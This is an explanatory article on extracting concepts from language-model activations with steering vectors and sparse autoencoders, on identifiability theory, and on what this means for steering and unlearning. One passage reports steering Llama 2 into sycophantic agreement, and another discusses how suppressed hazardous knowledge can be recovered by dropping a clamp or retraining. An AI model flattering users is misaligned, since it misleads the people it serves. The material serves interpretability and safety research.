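# Why the reliability of extracted concepts matters for steering and unlearning in language models

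## How concepts are extracted from a language model and used to change it

Concept extraction means searching inside a trained language model for numerical quantities that track properties a person could name, such as the tense of a sentence or the topic of a passage. It is part of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks as well as what they output. Researchers extract concepts partly to understand models and partly to change them. Once a quantity seems to track a concept, they can raise or lower it while the model runs and see whether the text changes to match, a practice called steering. Making a model lose dangerous or private knowledge is usually called unlearning.

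Steering and unlearning both depend on labeling a quantity in the model with the concept it is thought to represent. For example, someone decides that a certain quantity represents "past tense", edits it, and expects the tense to change and little else to change with it.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of numbers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 entries.

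Most work on extraction looks at the residual stream, a running total of the updates to each token's vector. Each layer computes two updates and adds both to the vector it received. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other comes from a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector on its own. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the activation at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Because the model builds its activations by addition, adding to them is a natural way to intervene.

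Such interventions are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space. The projection φ·h measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation h, and adding a multiple of φ to h makes the concept more prominent in the output. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept corresponds to a direction, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, while in the weak version only some concepts do. The evidence that Barez and colleagues collect supports the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and moving activations along a single direction changes the model's behaviour, but other researchers have found representations that are curved or that involve several interacting subspaces.

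If concepts are directions, most of them do not line up with a single neuron, that is, with one entry of the vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in small networks. They trained a network to compress five synthetic input properties of varying importance into two dimensions.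 When the properties were usually present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

When directions overlap, they interfere with each other, so the presence of one property looks like the faint presence of others. Sparsity matters because rare properties seldom occur together and so interfere less often. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each property to have its own, so polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition.

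### Extraction with and without labels

The supervised route starts from a concept someone has already chosen. The researcher collects prompts x⁺ that show the concept and prompts x⁻ that don't, runs both sets through the model, and subtracts the average activations:

v = mean h(x⁺) − mean h(x⁻)

The result is a steering vector. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes computing a candidate vector for each layer and token position, then picking one of them.

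*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) presents a widely used form of this recipe. It uses hundreds of pairs of prompts, whereas an earlier method used a single pair and worked inconsistently across behaviours. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question and differ only in the final letter, A or B, one of which matches the behaviour of interest. Keeping everything else constant should cancel out whatever is irrelevant. The letter still affects the activations, which always separate by A and B, but from about a third of the way through the layers they also separate by behaviour.

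To steer the model, the researchers added the vector, times a positive or negative multiplier, at every token position after the user's prompt. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted. The effects varied by concept. On multiple-choice questions in the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector and to 0.56 when they subtracted it. Large multipliers also made the text worse, so the researchers kept to a modest range.

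The unsupervised route starts with no concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in the model. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. It is much larger than the activation: Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give 16, 32 and 64 times as typical ratios, and their own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

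L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

averaged over the sample. The first term is the reconstruction error, and S(z) is a penalty that grows as more features become active. The number λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- **ReLU** SAEs set negative values to zero and use the sum of the feature values (the L1 norm) as the penalty, which pushes weak features down to nothing.
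- **TopK** SAEs keep the k largest values for each activation and zero the rest, so they need no penalty at all.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, zero anything below it and leave anything above it unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active features (the L0 norm).

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced a later variant that applies the TopK limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.

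The L1 penalty depends on the size of a feature value as well as its presence, so the SAE systematically underestimates the values of active features. The newer designs exist largely because of this problem. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU to separate detecting whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. An SAE can also lower the L1 penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking all its feature values and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so developers usually fix each column's length at one.

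SAEs can be trained on very large models, but their reconstructions lose some of the information the model uses to predict text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

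Training produces features that are numbered but unlabelled. To label one, a researcher (or, more often now, another language model) reads the passages where its value is highest and guesses what they have in common. The training loss doesn't ensure that this guess is good, because it has no term for matching one feature to one concept. A concept can be split across several features or partly absorbed by a more specialised one. The word "feature" can also cause confusion because it has two senses. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. In the plainer sense, a feature is one coordinate that an extraction method has produced, together with its direction, and it may not match any concept.

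### Three edits, worked by hand

With a direction in hand there are three common ways to use it.

The simplest intervention is to **add** a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv. This shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of its current value, and works for a steering vector or a column of an SAE's dictionary. The other two interventions, ablation and clamping, depend on the feature's current value, which an SAE's encoder supplies. For a steering vector, the projection of the activation on its direction can be used instead. To **ablate** a feature, we set its value to zero, or sometimes to its average. Without an SAE, setting it to zero means subtracting the activation's component along the direction. To **clamp** a feature, we set it to a chosen value, often a negative one when the aim is suppression.

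Since SAE reconstructions are imperfect, it matters how the edited features get back into the model. Simply decoding them would throw away whatever the SAE failed to capture, and the researcher couldn't tell the effect of the edit from the effect of that loss. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the version that avoids this:

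h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the list of feature values after the edit. Only the difference goes in, and the reconstruction error stays where it was. The two extraction routes can also be combined. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that amplifies selected SAE features in this error-preserving way and then takes a difference of means between the results to get a single steering vector.

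Suppose that activations have only two dimensions and that the model represents three concepts as directions of length one: past tense (1, 0), positive sentiment (0.6, 0.8) and formality (−0.6, 0.8). A token in a neutral past-tense sentence has the activation h = (2, 0.5), which is 2 units of past tense plus a remainder of (0, 0.5) from something else.

Suppose the SAE's dictionary contains exactly these three directions, and its encoder projects h onto each. The projections are 2 for tense, 1.6 for sentiment and −0.8 for formality. The 1.6 is mostly interference, because the sentence has no sentiment but the sentiment direction partly overlaps with the tense direction. A plain ReLU keeps the 1.6, and the reconstruction overshoots to (2.96, 1.28). Lowering the encoder's offset by 1.6 removes the false sentiment reading but also cuts tense to 0.4, which is the underestimation problem again.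 JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8, or TopK with k = 1, gives the correct values of 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is then (2, 0), with an error of (0, 0.5).

The table below shows the effect of each edit to the tense feature, using the JumpReLU values and keeping the error. The last three columns give the projection on each direction after the edit.

| Edit | New activation | Tense | Sentiment | Formality |
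| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Add 3 × the direction | (5, 0.5) | 5 | 3.4 | −2.6 |
| Ablate | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clamp to −3 | (−3, 0.5) | −3 | −1.4 | 2.2 |

Each edit changes tense exactly as intended. But adding the tense direction also pushes sentiment over the threshold of 1.8, so the same SAE would now report a positive sentence, and clamping tense to −3 pushes formality over the threshold too. The dictionary in this example is perfect, so these side effects come only from the overlap between directions. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions can be much closer to right angles, though there are also tens of thousands of directions. Clamping to −3 may also produce an activation unlike any the later layers have processed, because a JumpReLU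 feature is never negative on ordinary text.

### Suppressing knowledge and removing it

Unlearning means making a trained model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples of the knowledge to keep. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), most methods based on further training minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for each set, sometimes with a penalty for changing the original weights too much.

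Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only when the forget set is a definite part of the training data and the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without it. Much of the work on hazardous knowledge can't meet that definition, because it targets a subject rather than a list of documents. WMDP, a common benchmark for this work, measures whether accuracy drops on questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Yoon and colleagues would call this capability suppression. Their distinction would make the terms clearer, but the broader usage is established in research on SAEs.

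Suppressing a feature at run time differs in practice from changing the weights. If an operator clamps a "virology" feature to a negative value, the weights stay the same, so the knowledge is still in the model and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the clamp. A change to the weights is copied along with the model. SAE features can be used for both. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that suppress features on every input, guardrails that first classify the input and intervene only when it looks relevant, and methods such as CRISP that use the features to guide a lasting change to the weights.

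However, changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that knowledge is removed. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Yoon and colleagues cite cases where a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision, exposed information that was supposed to have been removed.

### From a label to an edit

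All of these interventions depend on the feature's label being accurate, and labels can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well on an automated test because it covered every case where the feature was active, even though it also covered many where the feature was inactive. Clamping that feature probably wouldn't keep a model from writing "stop".

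A better description of when the feature is active would fix the label, but an edit relies on what happens downstream when the feature's value changes. Barez and colleagues list three checks on this: ablating the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating it alone should produce the concept (sufficiency), and its effects should match that concept without bringing in others (specificity). A feature can pass one check and fail another. For instance, ablating the feature will do little to remove a concept that has a second route through the model, even when the label is accurate. More than one set of features may also fit the same activations, so a feature that passes may be only one of several candidates for the same label.

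## Why the same activations can yield different concepts

Two research teams could train extractors that fit the same activations equally well and still disagree about which concepts the activations contain. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from harmless changes such as the order of the results. When concepts aren't identifiable, collecting more text won't settle the disagreement, because both extractors will fit the new activations equally well.

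*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general method for working out when this ambiguity disappears. The motivation is partly practical, since two training runs of the same SAE can produce different features, and edits based on those features will then differ too.

### Concepts as hidden variables

In this framework, a hidden setting c of the concepts produces each activation x. These settings follow a probability distribution Q, which describes how common each concept is and which ones tend to occur together. A mixing process K turns c into x, either deterministically or with some randomness. Researchers observe only the distribution of activations, P, so extracting concepts means finding a pair (Q, K) that reproduces P. "Concept" here means any hidden variable in such a pair, including variables that nobody could name.

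Each pair implies its own extractor through Bayes' rule:

H(c | x) = K(x | c) Q(c) / P(x)

If mixing is deterministic and one-to-one, the extractor is simply the mixing process in reverse.

Squires and Ravikumar give a tiny example in which two pairs produce the same activations but imply different extractors. Suppose an activation has only two possible values, u and v, and each occurs half the time. Here are two explanations:

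- **Noisy mixing.** The hidden state is a three quarters of the time and b the rest. State a produces u with probability 2/3 and v with probability 1/3, while b always produces v. So u occurs with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.
- **Exact mixing.** Two hidden states, a′ and b′, are equally common. State a′ always produces u, and b′ always produces v.

Suppose the activation is v. Under exact mixing, the hidden state is certainly b′. Under noisy mixing, it is a or b with equal probability. An appendix to the paper gives another explanation that fits equally well, in which both states are equally common and each produces its usual value three quarters of the time. The hidden state is then the second one with probability 3/4. These explanations attribute different shares of the randomness to the concepts and the mixing, and observing more activations, however many, cannot show which is correct.

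### One instruction, two edits

For someone who wants to change a model, the trouble starts when an instruction about concepts has to become an operation on activations. Let h be the extractor (a function here, not an activation), and let f_c be an edit at the level of concepts, such as "set concept 1 to zero". The corresponding edit to the activation is

f_x = h⁻¹ ∘ f_c ∘ h

which reads from right to left: extract the concepts, change them, and convert the result back into an activation. This requires h to be one-to-one. SAEs satisfy that only approximately. The person giving the instruction chooses only f_c, and the extractor determines the rest.

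Suppose two concepts are independent standard Gaussian variables (bell curves with mean zero and variance one) and activations have two dimensions. Extractor A takes the two coordinates of the activation as the two concepts. Extractor B first rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so its concept 1 has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and its concept 2 the direction (−0.71, 0.71).

Both extractors fit perfectly. The density of a pair of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of activations is perfectly round and looks the same from every angle. The coordinates along B's axes are also independent standard Gaussians. But the two extractors turn the same instructions into different edits, shown here for the activation (3, 1):

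| Instruction | Under A | Under B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise concept 1 by 2 | (5, 1), a move of (2, 0) | (4.41, 2.41), a move of about (1.41, 1.41) |
| Set concept 1 to zero | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

The last entry comes from projecting (3, 1) onto B's first direction, which gives 2.83, and subtracting 2.83 times that direction, which is (2, 2). If A has the true concepts, B's edit removes only two of the three units of concept 1 and has the unintended effect of changing concept 2 from 1 to −1. If B has the true concepts, A's edit goes wrong in the same way. The activations give no reason to prefer either extractor.

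When an extractor's axes are rotated by an angle θ from the true ones, ablating its concept 1 leaves a share sin²θ of the true concept's variance in place and removes the same share of the other concept's variance, measured across the whole distribution. This share is half at 45 degrees and about 3% at 10 degrees. A small rotation may therefore be tolerable for steering, but for unlearning, leaving even a few percent in place could matter if someone is trying to recover the knowledge.

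Some edits come out the same under both extractors. "Set both concepts to zero" gives (0, 0) under A and B alike, as it would for any rotation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, treat this as a general point: a task can have a well-defined answer, even when the model behind it is ambiguous, as long as the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer. For edits the condition is easy to write down. If two extractors differ by a transformation τ, so that h′ = τ ∘ h, they produce the same edit exactly when

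τ⁻¹ ∘ f_c ∘ τ = f_c

This means that suppressing a whole group of features can be safe when suppressing any one of them isn't, provided the ambiguity only shuffles information within the group. It also means that "harmless" depends somewhat on the edit. If the units of a feature are ambiguous, setting it to zero still has a definite meaning, but raising it by 2 or clamping it to −3 does not, until someone fixes a scale. (Steering vectors have a similar problem, because different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output.)

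### The intersection theorem

The rotation survives in this example because both sets of assumptions permit it. Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem turns that observation into a general test. Let 𝒬 be the set of concept distributions that a researcher is willing to consider and 𝒦 the set of mixing processes. Each set has its own collection of permitted transformations:

- T(𝒬) contains every τ that turns one allowed concept distribution into another allowed one.
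- T(𝒦) contains every τ that a switch to another allowed mixing process can hide. If mixing is a deterministic function g, these are the transformations g⁻¹ ∘ g′ for pairs of allowed functions.

A rival set of concepts has to satisfy both kinds of assumption. So if G is a group of changes that the researcher considers harmless, the concepts are identifiable up to G whenever

T(𝒬) ∩ T(𝒦) ⊆ G

There are two technical conditions. First, all allowed concept distributions must assign probability zero to the same events. Second, every allowed mixing process must consist of a continuous one-to-one function followed by a noise step that is the same for every process and never turns two different distributions into the same one. Adding Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance is one such step. The two-state example violates the second condition because exact and noisy mixing can't share such a noise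 step.

To prove the result under these conditions, suppose two models produce the same distribution of activations. Both models add noise in the same way, and the noise keeps different distributions different, so their distributions must already have matched before the noise. Both functions are one-to-one, so applying one and then the inverse of the other gives a transformation τ from one set of concepts to the other. This τ turns one allowed concept distribution into another, and switching functions cancels its effect on the activations, so τ belongs to both collections.

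Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved an earlier version for mixing by a one-to-one function, and Squires and Ravikumar extended it to more kinds of random mixing. When judging an extraction method, I find it most useful to check that each assumption eliminates transformations from one collection or the other.

### Independent concepts

For example, independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals, assumes that the hidden variables are statistically independent, that they do not outnumber the activation's dimensions, and that mixing is linear and one-to-one. Squires and Ravikumar also set each hidden variable's variance to one, which fixes its units.

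Linear mixing can compensate for any invertible matrix T applied to the concepts, so T(𝒦) contains all invertible matrices. The concept assumptions narrow this set by requiring the concepts' covariance to be the identity matrix I both before and after the transformation. This gives T I Tᵀ = I, which only rotations and reflections satisfy. If the concepts are Gaussian, the assumptions allow every rotation and reflection, and extractors A and B both remain possible.

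In 1994 the statistician Pierre Comon showed that the ambiguity from rotations disappears if at most one of the variables is Gaussian. This follows from Darmois's theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, then every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. For example, if the two Gaussian concepts are replaced with uniform ones that range from −1.73 to 1.73, the activations form a square. Relative to B's axes, the square is a diamond, so when B's concept 1 is at its maximum of 2.45, in a corner, B's concept 2 has to be zero. B's concepts are therefore dependent, which rules B out.

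Squires and Ravikumar state that the result identifies the variables up to order alone. Strictly, the signs are also undetermined, since flipping a variable's sign preserves independence, variance and non-Gaussianity. An operator could determine the sign by steering in each direction and looking at the output.

ICA's assumptions fit language models poorly, though. Concepts in text are rarely independent (legal topics and formal style go together, for example), and under superposition there are more concepts than dimensions. ICA also requires linear mixing, because independence isn't enough to identify anything useful when nonlinear mixing is unrestricted.

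### Sparse concepts

Sparse dictionaries replace the assumption that concepts are independent with the assumption that at most s concepts are active at once. They also allow more concepts than dimensions. Mixing is still linear, so x = D c, where the columns of D are the concept directions.

The guarantee depends on the spark of D, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with nonzero weights equals zero. Under Squires and Ravikumar's theorem, a version of a classical result, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale if the spark is greater than 2s.

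The factor of two comes from comparing two explanations of the same activation. Suppose c and c′ each have at most s active concepts and D c = D c′. Their difference, c − c′, has at most 2s nonzero entries, and D maps it to zero. If the spark of D is greater than 2s, any 2s columns of D are linearly independent, so the difference must be zero and the two explanations are the same.

That argument assumes the dictionary is known. A further argument shows that the dictionary itself is unique. Any transformation between two rival sets of concepts must turn every s-sparse setting into another s-sparse setting, so it maps each group of s concepts onto a group of s concepts. The groups that contain concept i share only that concept, so their images can share only one concept. Each concept therefore maps to a single concept, though its index and scale may change.

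The earlier worked example, with past tense at (1, 0), positive sentiment at (0.6, 0.8) and formality at (−0.6, 0.8), shows what happens when the condition fails. Any two of these directions are independent, but three directions in a plane never are, so the spark is 3. That is enough if only one concept is active at a time. If two can be active, the activation (0, 1.6) has at least two explanations:

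- 1 unit of sentiment plus 1 unit of formality
- 1.2 units of tense plus 2 units of formality

Ablating formality leaves (0.6, 0.8) in the first case, which is pure positive sentiment, and (1.2, 0) in the second, which is pure past tense. Both cases use the same dictionary, so agreeing on the directions isn't enough to make an edit well defined.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a general version of this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder that uses the problematic directions, another encoder reconstructs the activations just as accurately with different active features.

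### Where ordinary sparse autoencoders fall short

Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce a minimum spark. Without one, different sets of feature values may give the same activation, so mixing may not be one-to-one and the theorem no longer applies. We therefore can't rule out ambiguity from an SAE's design alone, though a particular SAE may still be unambiguous.

The encoder causes a separate problem. Finding the sparsest explanation of an activation requires a hard search, which an SAE replaces with one matrix multiplication and a simple cutoff. Squires and Ravikumar recommend treating this encoder as an approximation to the true inverse. So even with a good dictionary, the feature values an operator edits may not be the unique correct ones.

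Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic about TopK SAEs, which enforce sparsity exactly. They point out that if encoding D c returns c for every allowed c, two different sparse settings can't produce the same activation, so the spark condition must hold. The argument is correct, but training rewards accurate reconstruction of real activations, which is a weaker requirement than recovering every allowed sparse setting.

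### Checking a dictionary after training

One remedy is to train the SAE as usual and then test its dictionary. If the dictionary's spark exceeds 2s, the model is identifiable, but only among models that meet the spark condition. Squires and Ravikumar stress that another model with a lower spark could still produce the same activations.

Computing the spark exactly is NP-hard. For an SAE with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, a brute-force check would have to cover about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns. The standard shortcut, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) covers, uses mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns:

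spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ

Certifying 40 active features this way requires μ below 1/79, or about 0.013. But only so many directions can be kept that far apart in a given space. The Welch bounds, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies to SAE features, imply that 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, so even an ideal dictionary of this size could pass the shortcut test for at most 15 active features. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against a dictionary, since its true spark may be far higher than the bound. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead builds the property in, using a decoder whose structure ensures a spark above 2s.

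Passing an exact spark test doesn't guarantee that columns can be told apart in practice. Two columns a hundredth of a degree apart are linearly independent, but with any reconstruction error, it would be practically impossible to tell which was active. Practical recovery therefore depends on how close the columns come to cancelling out, which the restricted isometry property limits by requiring the length of D c to stay close to the length of c for every sparse c.

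That property is also infeasible to check in full, so Nelson and colleagues check it only for combinations of features that occur in the data. For the features active on either of two inputs, they check how close the corresponding columns are to perpendicular. They prove that two separately trained SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and feature values, up to order and sign, if this condition holds, reconstruction error is low, and the features occur in varied enough combinations. While formalising the proof in the Lean proof language, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about how varied the combinations must be was too weak, and replaced it.

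Their results on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, suggest that the check is informative but incomplete. Adding it to the training loss of an SAE that permits negative feature values improved the score from 0.183 to 0.114, where zero is ideal. When a separate solver computed the feature values, the overlap in active features between training runs rose from 40% to 47%. With the SAE's own encoder, however, the overlap fell from 63% to 53%, even though the dictionary had improved.

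The guarantee also covers only the distribution of activations on which the SAE was trained, and a strong steering edit can leave that distribution.

### Data, assumptions and labels

All of these identifiability results describe what happens with unlimited data. Squires and Ravikumar work with the distribution of activations as if a researcher knew it exactly. The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues use requires k × C(d, k)² suitably chosen samples, where d is the number of features, k is the number active at once and C(d, k) is the number of possible combinations. With 4,096 features and 40 active, that is more than 10¹⁹⁴ samples, while Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens.

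The formula probably far overestimates how much data is needed. In a synthetic test with 16 directions, 3 of them active, the formula gives a requirement of 940,800 samples, but Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs nearly recovered the true dictionary from 50,000. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives different conditions, under which the number of samples must at least match the number of features. Nobody has shown how much data is enough for a real language model.

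Training can also fail to recover the true features even when the data would support recovering them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features uniquely minimize the SAE loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every activation contains at most one of them. When more features are active at once, the true features can shrink or vanish from the solution.

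The results also assume that the true process belongs to the class of models being considered. If activations aren't sparse sums of fixed directions, no model in the class reproduces them, and Squires and Ravikumar leave open what identifiability means then. Even if activations are such sums, their sparse guarantee assumes that every combination of up to s concepts can occur. Real concepts often form hierarchies that rule out some combinations. For example, a passage about jazz is always about music, so the concept "jazz" never occurs without "music".

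Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out exactly what remains ambiguous in that case. Let a₁ be the direction for the parent concept and a₂ the direction for the child, with values z₁ and z₂. For any λ ≥ 0,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs, so testing when the features fire can't distinguish them, but they give different edits. If music is (1, 0), jazz is (0, 1) and a passage has the activation (2, 1), ablating jazz on the left-hand side gives (2, 0). With λ = 1, the jazz direction becomes (−1, 1), and ablating it gives (3, 0), which increases the music component from 2 to 3.

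Peng and colleagues are still hopeful about SAEs. They prove that when all combinations of concepts do occur, the true dictionary is unique even among rivals of other sizes, unless the rival uses more features per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many per input. In their experiments on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained. This is evidence of shared structure, but a match required a cosine of only 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Extractors A and B would barely count as a match, and ablating with the wrong one leaves half the target in place.

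Extra information can reduce the need for strong assumptions. Squires and Ravikumar suggest extending their framework to labels and other weak supervision. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn from the differences between paired texts.

Finally, a variable can be identifiable without matching anything a person would name. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk through their window and might coin the single word "sidewalktree". If two concepts always occur together in the training text, an extractor can recover their combination every time, with the same direction and the same values, and still provide no way to change one without the other. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between training runs as a minimum requirement. If two runs disagree, at least one has missed the true concepts, but they can agree on a variable that mixes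 several concepts.

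## What trained sparse autoencoders recover

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers cannot check directly how many of them an SAE has found. Instead, they can train SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions, or train several SAEs on the same real activations and see whether the dictionaries match. On both tests, SAEs usually do worse than their reconstruction scores suggest.

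### A test with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to stand in for concepts. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of the active directions, about 20 on average, and each direction was active independently of the others. This gives 32 directions per dimension, which is close to the ratios in real SAEs. Earlier synthetic tests typically used about 2.

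They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on this data. (A Matryoshka SAE has a nested dictionary, and each inner portion is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own.) They gave every SAE exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, two numbers that nobody knows for a real model. They measured recovery by the cosine between each true direction and the closest column of the trained dictionary, looking for values above 0.8. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

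When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200) but still had an explained variance of about 0.67. In a second version, the frequencies were uneven, as in real text, ranging from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the other types 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four, even though TopK had recovered roughly five times as many directions as the others.

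These results don't establish that TopK solves the problem. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on active features makes training less likely to settle on an alternative dictionary, but this seems to depend on choosing the right limit. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, with 128 true directions, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the limit rose from 20 to 50. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where partly random versions of the SAE scored about as well as the fully trained one.

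The least realistic assumption in the setup is that the directions are independent. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a benchmark with correlated directions, TopK still did better than BatchTopK. The average cosine between a true direction and its closest column was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK, and explained variance was 0.90 and 0.80, respectively.

### Why good reconstruction can hide missing concepts

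The failure with equal frequencies occurred even though the true dictionary was identifiable. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark is 101, and identifiability with 20 active directions requires only a spark above 40. But that guarantee applies to exact reconstruction, and many dictionaries can reach an explained variance of 0.67.

A rough calculation shows how easily a dictionary can reconstruct an activation without containing any true directions. Given any vector in 100 dimensions and 3,200 random directions unrelated to it, the closest direction will typically have a cosine of about 0.34 with the vector, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. That part can be subtracted and the process repeated with the direction closest to what remains. If each step removed 12% of the remainder, only about 8% would be left after 20 steps.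 In practice, later steps are somewhat less efficient and an SAE's encoder can't search this carefully, but the dictionary could clearly still reconstruct most of the activation.

Uneven frequencies add a second problem, because a direction contributes to the total variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active. In this experiment, the most common 8% of the directions account for about 55% of the variance, and the rarest half together account for about 0.7%. An SAE could therefore ignore 1,600 of the 3,200 directions and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. It improves more in training by using its columns to describe common combinations in finer detail than by using them to represent the rare directions.

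This bias matters for unlearning because hazardous knowledge is usually rare in the general text used to train SAEs. Suppose an operator wants to suppress a particular laboratory technique and the dictionary has no feature for it. A search for the best match will still return something, perhaps a feature for microbiology in general. Clamping that feature would damage a lot of harmless knowledge and leave intact any part of the technique that lies outside the feature's direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that improve coverage of rare concepts by changing the training sample or giving poorly reconstructed cases more weight, but an operator has to suspect that a concept is missing before using them.

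### How far training runs agree

With real activations, the simplest check is to train the same SAE twice, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same data in the same order. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing between the two SAEs' features with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

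Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained with different random seeds on one multi-layer perceptron in Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it much better than one that falls to zero.

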